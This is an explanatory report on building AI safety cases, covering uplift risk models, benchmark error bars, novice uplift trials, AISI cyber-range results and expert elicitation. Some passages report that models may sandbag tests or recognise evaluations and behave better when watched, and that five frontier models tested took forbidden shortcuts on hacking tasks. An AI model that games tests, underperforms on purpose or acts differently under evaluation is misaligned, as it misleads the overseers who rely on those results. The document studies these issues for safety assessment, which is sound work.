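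The developer asks a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how much time the safeguards cost them. Threat specialists estimate the other inputs: how many serious attempts at causing large-scale harm novices make in a year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how long people persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time spent. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the time people spend is distributed, the expected yearly harm is

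R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success across people who persist for different lengths of time. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, using a different curve p(t) for each. The difference between the two is the uplift. (The paper prints the curve for an unprotected assistant in the formula for a world without one, but its definitions show that this is a slip.)

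To obtain the curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts from the curve for an unprotected one and adds the red team's lost time. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per month with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the extra time that safeguards add to r requests. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The user reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose that safeguards add a month and a half to every month of useful work. A person who would have had a 2% chance after two months then needs five months to reach it. With ten attempts a year lasting six months on average, and $100 million of damage per success, some invented success rates give these results:

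| | Chance of success gained per month | Expected yearly harm | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | $12 million | |
| Unprotected assistant | 1.0% | $60 million | $48 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.4% | $24 million | $12 million |

In this example, the safeguards remove three-quarters of the added harm. They can be breakable, as long as breaking them takes people enough time.

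Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, admit that some are false, and say that a developer can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that people keep making the same requests in the same order, however slow the process becomes. If safeguards added more than four months to each month of work in the example, people would stop using the assistant, but the formula would give a negative uplift, as if the assistant made the world safer.

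The formula also assumes that the number of attempts, a, is the same with and without the assistant, but Murray's cyber models suggest that AI attracts more attackers. A developer could enter a higher a for the case with the assistant, but that figure would have to come from expert judgement because a red team's lost time can't be used to estimate it.

The developer also repeats the calculation after release, while the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. In one simulation, Clymer's team made all the safeguards fail suddenly. Because attempts take months, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who responded within one month would have acted in time. This argument does not work for harms that someone could cause within days, which the team leave as an open problem. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more useful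 than no model.

### Where the estimate sits in a safety case

Clymer's team build their safety case around this estimate. Recast as a CAE tree and shortened, with T for the highest acceptable level of added harm, it looks like this:

- Claim: the assistant adds no more than T to the expected harm from one class of risk.
  - Claim: it could exceed T only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
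    - Evidence node: experts' assessment of capability tests.
  - Claim: with the safeguards in place, the harm added through that pathway stays below T.
    - Claim: the estimated upper bound for the coming month is below T.
      - Evidence node: the output of the uplift model.
    - Side-claim: the red-team test is cautious. The requests are representative, the red team is more competent than real novices, the safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and the model behaves as it will in use.
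    - Side-claim: the assumptions and inputs of the uplift model are cautious.
      - Evidence node: expert assessment.
    - Side-claim: the bound allows for a sudden failure of the safeguards.
      - Evidence node: expert assessment.
    - Side-claim: the developer corrects any problem within one month.
  - Claim: the safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The number is a single evidence node, and most of the tree is there to justify it. In the original, the only support given for the model's assumptions, its inputs and the simulation of a sudden failure is the phrase "expert assessment". A reviewer who rejects an inability argument for relying too much on opinion would find the same problem here, although each judgement is about a stated quantity that another expert can dispute.

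Doubt about the side-claims also adds to the risk. Suppose the limit T is $15 million, so the $12 million estimate is acceptable, but reviewers are 90% confident that the safeguards work as the test suggests. If the remaining 10% is the chance that the safeguards do nothing, the average added harm is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 48, or $15.6 million, which is above the limit.

Murray's team accept that high confidence in a whole safety case requires very high confidence in every part, but believe that ranges and repeated sampling still let them make top-level claims with high confidence. This is true of uncertainty that the experts expressed within the model. If 95% of the samples fall below a limit, the developer can report that. But the samples all come from the same model, so the developer cannot use them to check whether the model left something out.

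### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Omissions are a bigger problem for a safety case than for other uses of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues warn that if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the risk, many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. A safety case has to show that the risk is below a limit, which a lower bound cannot do, although a lower bound above the limit would show that the system is too dangerous.

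Murray and colleagues reply that they had to give up some breadth because experts could not make credible estimates without a detailed scenario. They also expected new kinds of attack to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. To compare their results with a limit on total harm, they propose working out how each scenario relates to the wider category and adjusting the limit to match. For instance, if the modelled scenarios accounted for a quarter of the harm, a limit of $100 million would become $25 million. This is sensible for established crimes with known losses, but nobody has a basis for estimating the fraction for attacks without precedent.

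Estimates may also be too low within a scenario. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, which allows for routes to success that nobody has listed, but Murray's team set it to zero for simplicity. They also treat the AI system's benchmark results as accurate. If testers failed to bring out the system's abilities, or it deliberately underperformed, every estimate based on those results would be too low. The team expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once they include it.

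Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Disagreement between the models would show which assumptions matter most. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models that leave out the same scenario can agree and all be wrong.

### Exact figures from rough inputs

Goemans and colleagues feared that a figure for overall risk would suggest more rigour than anyone has achieved. The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows why. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and choose values for how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase the volume and success of each. They estimate that offering the model through a service open to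 anyone would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

The result is proportional to the starting figure for global losses, so the interval for that figure alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The other inputs are the team's illustrative values. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill crime, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation leaves out the effect of their use. If defensive AI offset three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

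Anterola's team therefore draw only one firm conclusion, that unrestricted public access adds more than $1 billion a year in losses. This holds across the whole range of inputs because the estimate is so far above $1 billion. They borrow that limit from a Californian law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, and they stress that most of their total consists of many small losses. Whether access for vetted users only would be acceptable depends on the inputs. To get below the limit, the restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, which the team offer as a target for auditors to check. Rough inputs can therefore be enough when the risk is far from the limit, but a developer most needs a number when the risk is close to it.

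Murray's team respond to the criticism of false precision by publishing ranges along with their numbers, so that experts can see where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank countermeasures in the same order. This is a good reason to use risk models to set priorities. It helps less with a safety case, because a ranking cannot show that harm is below a certain level, as the developer has to do.

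Participants at Jackson's workshop doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with so little data, and favoured combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude right. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes a large Bayesian network that analysts update as evidence arrives. According to Jackson and colleagues, the network would include defences as well as attackers' abilities, which Murray's cyber models do not represent in detail. Without extensions, though, it could not capture feedback, such as attackers changing tactics in response to a new defence.

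### Risks without a historical record

There are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a fundamental difficulty and suggest partial checks. For example, if the final estimate hardly changes when a doubtful input varies widely, an error in that input matters less.

Murray and colleagues want to test their predictions where data exists. They propose registering forecasts before the results of uplift experiments come in. One of their models also predicts that once AI has mastered BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain type, enough for security companies to notice. This prediction is valuable because it could turn out to be wrong. But AI models keep improving while analysts wait for the data, so it would be hard to attribute a change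 in attacks to one level of capability. A correct prediction would also provide little evidence about rare disasters. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, and the team acknowledge that this probably underestimates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately.

The team believe the method should also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. When Anterola and colleagues applied it to biological weapons, they drew up the stages but declined to calculate a risk. For cybercrime, analysts can check their estimates of the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage against observations. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of past cases is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete sequence succeed, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts can still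 give probabilities, but analysts have no data with which to correct them.

Anterola's team found no existing test that was still hard enough for the best models, accepted across companies and relevant to the whole route to harm. Most tests measure knowledge, while the main obstacles are practical. If a practical stage has a 1% chance of success, doubling the chance at an earlier stage still leaves the total below 1%. The team warn against relying on this limit for long, because automation is reducing the practical obstacles and because a single probability understates the chance of completing a stage when there are several ways to do it. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on better estimates, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

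Anterola's team consider it infeasible at present to model the harm from AI systems that automate AI research, because nothing comparable has happened before. They propose that developers instead treat a system as crossing the threshold if it makes AI advance at least five times faster than the existing trend for three months. Analysts can measure the speed of progress without estimating harm, but a safety case that used this threshold would need a separate argument that slower progress is safe.

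## What a benchmark score shows about real-world capability

All three approaches use test scores. Goemans and colleagues, for example, compare a score with a human baseline, while Murray and colleagues turn it into a probability. Any of the approaches can go wrong because a score only roughly measures how well the model does on tasks of that kind, or because those tasks are a poor guide to what the model can do outside the test. Statistics can describe how rough the measurement is, but only by assuming that the tasks are the right ones.

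### Error bars

Suppose a model solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks, or 45%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true figure. If the model either solves a task or fails it, the standard error is

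SE = √[ s(1 − s) / n ],

where s is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 18 out of 40 it is 7.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from about 30% to 60%. If apprentices would score 35%, or 60%, this test cannot show whether the model is better or worse than they are.

Miller recommends comparing two test-takers task by task, because some tasks are easy for everyone and taking the difference on each task removes that shared variation. Suppose one test-taker solves 45% of 40 tasks, another solves 35% of the same tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is then 15 points, compared with 21 if the analyst treats the results as unrelated. Even the smaller margin is larger than the gap, so the results don't establish which test-taker is better.

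These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but benchmark questions often come in groups. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a hacking test may have several tasks that involve the same piece of software. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j that share a group, counted in both orders. The term is positive if a model tends to pass or fail whole groups together. On a reading test called DROP, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In an extreme case, the 40 hacking tasks might involve eight systems with five tasks each, and the model might solve either all five or none. The test then carries as much information as eight tasks, and the interval around 45% stretches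 from about 10% to 80%.

Running the same tasks again helps only a little. With K runs of each task, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n,

where Var(x) reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and E(σ²) is the average variation between runs of one task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where tasks are evenly spread from impossible to trivial, no amount of repetition removes more than two-thirds of the variance. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks with five runs each, therefore reports two intervals. One shows how much the score would move if the same tasks were run again, and the other, which is the headline figure, how much it would move with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. A safety case needs the headline figure, since attackers will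 not restrict themselves to the tasks in a benchmark.

Human baselines need error bars too. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compared models with people on 37 reasoning questions. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile. Having only five human test-takers added about as much uncertainty as the small number of questions. A baseline from a handful of apprentice hackers would have the same weakness.

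Evaluators still mostly publish scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which offers software for calculating them. Some government testers do include error bars. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on a Chinese model, gives 95% intervals for its exploit-writing results.

### No successes in 40 tasks

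The usual standard-error formula fails when a model solves nothing, which is the result that would best support an inability argument. The score s and the standard error are then both zero, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against the formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which give a sensible range even when the score is zero.

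An upper bound is easy to calculate by hand. If the model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing 40 independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of tasks, which gives 7.5%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the full calculation to AI agents that have completed ten supervised actions without a mistake, and gets an upper bound of 26% on their failure rate.

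Whether 7.2% is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. At that rate, someone who makes 40 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also holds only if the 40 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter. Test designers don't draw hacking tasks at random from the weaknesses in real power grids. They choose tasks that are safe to run and that a computer can score, and they usually know a solution in advance. If real infrastructure has a type of weakness that the benchmark leaves out, the 7% bound does not apply to it. Ten runs of each task are also not 400 independent trials, as Miller's variance formula shows.

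### How much clean testing a low rate needs

For a claim about skill, a bound of a few per cent may be good enough. A claim that a model almost never does something harmful needs a much lower one, and the number of clean trials grows in proportion:

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Independent trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
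| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises these numbers. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software, warns that they rise steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out the equivalent for systems that run continuously, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody had any prior view of its failure rate, the chance that it survives another t hours is

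t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When the future period t is as long as the failure-free period t₀ already observed, the odds of no failure are even, which is the figure Bloomfield and Rushby quote. To be 99% sure of one more year without a failure, an engineer would need 99 failure-free years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the remaining confidence in aircraft software must come from sources other than testing, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system. AI developers have less of that knowledge, because they train their models and cannot inspect a design.

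*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that clean results, those with no harmful answers, are still evidence, but that their strength depends on how common the failure is. Kaur, who works at a security company, asks how far a clean result should shift a reviewer between two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result favours the lower one by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean trials cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. Benchmarks can therefore certify that a common failure has become rarer, but for rare catastrophic failures Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger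 benchmarks and look for other evidence.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing until the results look good and then stopping. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however many times they check it, so they can stop as soon as it falls below a limit they set beforehand. The bound covers only failures on the kind of inputs they tested.

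### From the tasks to the skill

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half aimed to measure something with a contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. A developer cannot assume that anyone has checked whether a benchmark with "cyber" in its name measures hacking ability. In 2025, Murray and colleagues knew of no cybersecurity benchmark that linked particular scores to concrete threats.

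In a safety case, the side-claims beneath the score have to close this gap, and recent results have weakened several of them. One is that testers brought out everything the model can do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI had capped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and results kept improving with larger budgets up to that cap. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI used a newer version of the model the second time, better testing explains only part of the change. Either way, a safety case that relied on the April result would have been out of date in about a month.

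The April failure was also poor evidence about industrial systems in particular. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the test did not measure the intended skill.

Leaked questions affect a different side-claim, that success on the tasks predicts success at the real work. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models written descriptions of software bugs and asked which file contained each bug, without showing them the code. The best result was 76% on bugs from a popular programming benchmark and 53% on bugs from projects outside it. The models had probably seen some of the benchmark's projects in training. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so for an inability argument the error is on the cautious side. Leaks are a more serious problem for a developer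 who claims that a model refuses harmful requests, because if the test requests are public, the model can learn to refuse those and still answer similar ones.

Benchmarks also stop being informative when models score near the top of the scale. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of the company's 22 short challenges at least once. A better model could solve at most two more, so the set can no longer support the claim that a new model is about as capable as an old one, which requires a test that would register any difference that matters. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, although Astra was far ahead on the easier ones.

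Irregular's other scores raise a doubt about the cyber template's rule that developers should test the easiest routes to harm first:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. These differences may be noise. But if a model can fail tasks that people rate as easy and still solve ones they rate as hard, failing the easy tasks is weak evidence that it would fail harder ones.

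Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people and 50% for guessing. The experiment did not measure sandbagging, which means deliberately failing a test, but it removes one reason for confidence that sandbagging is impossible. It also weakens the side-claim in Clymer's safeguards case that a model behaves in the red-team test as it will in use, since a model would only need to behave better during the test to make that claim false.

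### What happened when people used the models

Trials that compare people with and without AI access come closer to measuring what an inability argument claims. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports one of the largest, run from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The team registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

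In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Because so few participants succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, running from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. When the team pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is the most likely interpretation, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or with a doubling of the chance of success.

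In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It also said the systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously do.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference. In another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. So models help novices a great deal with written problems and much less, if at all, with handling cells and liquids. A safety case about biological weapons also needs evidence about help with this physical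 work, which a benchmark made of written problems doesn't measure.

Zhang's team also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A benchmark score then overstates what a novice can achieve today, but it may be a fairly good estimate of what the same novice will achieve with a better tool or more practice.

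The pattern in cybersecurity was similar. According to the department's announcement, models succeeded on around 50% of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. Yet the RAND trial, with 157 participants, mostly found no clear uplift. The trial could only have detected large effects, because with about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 16 percentage points either way. Novices gained 18 points on the easiest challenges, but they were a smaller subgroup, so the margin of error on that result is wider.

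A lower result in a trial does not prove that a benchmark exaggerates capability, because a trial measures particular people using particular models through a particular interface. Coding agents later solved all of RAND's challenges. Trials also take months to run and publish, so by the time a result can support a safety case, the developer is usually asking about a newer model.

### Two models in AISI's hardest network

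AISI has been moving from single hacking tasks to simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of its researchers explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that this is partly because of the limits AISI found in capture-the-flag tests. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

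Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, and a specialist security company helped design its defences. A model starts on one machine with no login details and must obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

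| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78%, with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the test samples only one company network, however many times it is repeated.

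The result does show that these models can find and carry out a long attack that nobody prepared for them. Help Net Security describes them forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models are unlikely to have relied on leaked answers, because the range was new and had no official solution or internet connection. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what the public versions will do, but it suits an inability argument.

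The cyber template assumes a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would use a sixth of that money and take less than a day. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so nobody has shown that a data analyst could set up and direct such a run. But a developer who wanted to keep the inability claim would have to argue that setting up and directing the run is too hard for the analyst.

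Some conditions of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- Nobody was defending the network. It ran automatic protection software, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- An error in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers that they were supposed to break into first.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
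- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The largest gap between the test and a real attack is the absence of defenders. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert team time to notice it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, stressed that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. But 15 hours is short by the standards of a safety case. In Barrett's seven-day example, monitoring had a full day to detect an attack, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would have finished before that day was over.

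The router error weakens a different conclusion, that the models can break into a network from outside. In a statement that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI calls the models' actual starting point a "position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold inside a network, but not how often they could gain one. This limits the claim but doesn't make the result unrealistic, because criminals often get in with a stolen password or a phishing email. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

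Other conditions probably made the result too low. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. It bases this judgement partly on the 23 successful runs and partly on its knowledge of real networks.

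### Why a success outweighs a failure

The inability claim in the cyber template covers every realistic setting, so one success in any such setting refutes it, while a failure is evidence only about the setting tested. Even if AISI listed many shortcomings in the Zero Energy test, it would still be hard to defend the claim that these models cannot attack a hardened network without help. But if GPT-6.2 Astra had failed in all 12 runs, each possible improvement, such as a larger budget or a human guide, would have been a reason to doubt that it lacked the skill.

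Good's measure of evidence leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model with the skill solves a difficult task 30% of the time, and a model without it appears to solve the task 1% of the time because of a leaked answer or a scoring error. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 30, while a failure divides them by only 1.4 (0.99/0.70). A reviewer who started at even odds would be 97% sure after one success that the model has the skill, but only 59% sure after one failure that it doesn't. It would take about ten independent failures to offset one success, and failures are rarely independent because the same problem, such as too small a budget, can affect every run.

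A high score can also be misleading. When AISI checked five leading models for cheating in its hacking tests, all five took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds the hidden flag by an unintended route may not have the skill the task was meant to measure. A reviewer can detect a shortcut or a router error by reading the transcript of a successful run, but the transcript of a failed run does not contain the attack the model would have found with more time.

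The imbalance doesn't always hold. Kaur's calculation shows that a clean result can outweigh a single failure when the behaviour is common enough for its absence to be surprising. In the example above, 40 independent failures would be overwhelming evidence against the claim that the model succeeds 30% of the time. But to estimate that 30%, testers need a model that certainly has the skill, and no such model exists for a new kind of danger.

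Before December, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy cyber range could have meant that the range was impossible to break. The Astra models now break it almost every time, so Sol's failures are good evidence that it is less capable than the Astra models under the same test conditions. The failures are still poor evidence that Sol could not break into a weaker network.

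## Whether experts can supply reliable probabilities

Experts usually have to supply the probability of harm, because a test result, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into Zero Energy, does not provide one. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk modellers rely on experts partly to make up for evaluations that leave out adaptive opponents and multi-step attacks. They warn that relying too much on experts shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining estimates, meant to limit the misunderstandings and biases of an ordinary meeting.

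### From the Delphi method to the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), each expert first reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and disagree, and why some gave unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

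Convergence is hard to interpret, because people may change their answers after hearing a good argument or because they dislike standing out. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, is a modified Delphi procedure that does not require agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives four answers about a quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits.
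2. Discuss. The experts see one another's answers and talk them over with a facilitator. They clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question each other's reasoning.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second and final set of answers.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the final answers mathematically, for example by averaging them.

Experts choose their own confidence levels for the ranges they give, so analysts often rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30%, and she is 60% confident that the true value is between 20% and 50%. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 15% to 60%. The calculation assumes that her uncertainty spreads out evenly beyond the limits she gave, which she may not believe.

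### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average of experts' estimates gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives three values: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. They divide the possible answers into four bands. If she judges her own uncertainty well, then over many questions the truth should fall into the four bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ, the shares that actually occur sᵢ, and the number of questions N. Her calibration score is

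P( X ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) ),

where X has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The sum measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Two invented experts who answer ten questions show how sharply it separates people:

| | Truths in each of the four bands | Truths outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
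|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| Expert 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.0018 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen minimum. Even if Expert 2's information score were twice Expert 1's, Expert 1 would get nearly 200 times as much weight.

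Hemming and co-authors have shown how to add Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol. The weights do not always change the result much. Lorenz and Fritz note that in a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the weighted estimate for 2050 under strong warming was close to the unweighted one.

The method depends on finding calibration questions that resemble the real one. An analyst could ask cybersecurity experts how many ransomware attacks the police recorded last year. Accurate answers would show that the experts know about ransomware, but not that they can judge what a new AI model adds to it. In their cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight.

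### How nuclear regulators use elicitation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used expert elicitation for decades. For its 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Critics of earlier work had asked for clear principles for collecting and using expert opinion. Hora and Iman (1989) describe the principles the study adopted, such as choosing experts with diverse opinions and using up-to-date methods to elicit probabilities and reduce bias.

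The NRC also expected to see expert judgement in any application to build a store for spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In its *Branch technical position on the use of expert elicitation* (1996), the NRC committed to examining such judgements closely, along with the facts, before granting or refusing a licence. More recent guidance for its staff, by Xing and Morrow, covers issues where data are sparse or do not apply, uncertainty is great, or the problem is too complex to model accurately. They treat the experts' answers as one input to a decision. NRC staff have used elicitation to study how likely workers are to make mistakes when moving and connecting portable emergency equipment.

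This is a precedent for using experts' probabilities in safety decisions, though a regulator's acceptance does not show that the probabilities are accurate. Nuclear experts also fill gaps in models of plants that engineers designed and have operated for years. Historical data supply most of the baseline in Murray's cyber models, but the estimate of what AI adds comes entirely from elicitation.

### The Cybench workshop

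The malware estimates in Murray's pilot study came from a two-hour online workshop. Murray's team invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Eleven accepted, two of those could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. The team report that seven people answered every question and that two were excluded for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The published estimates come from seven people for the first two tasks and five for the last three.

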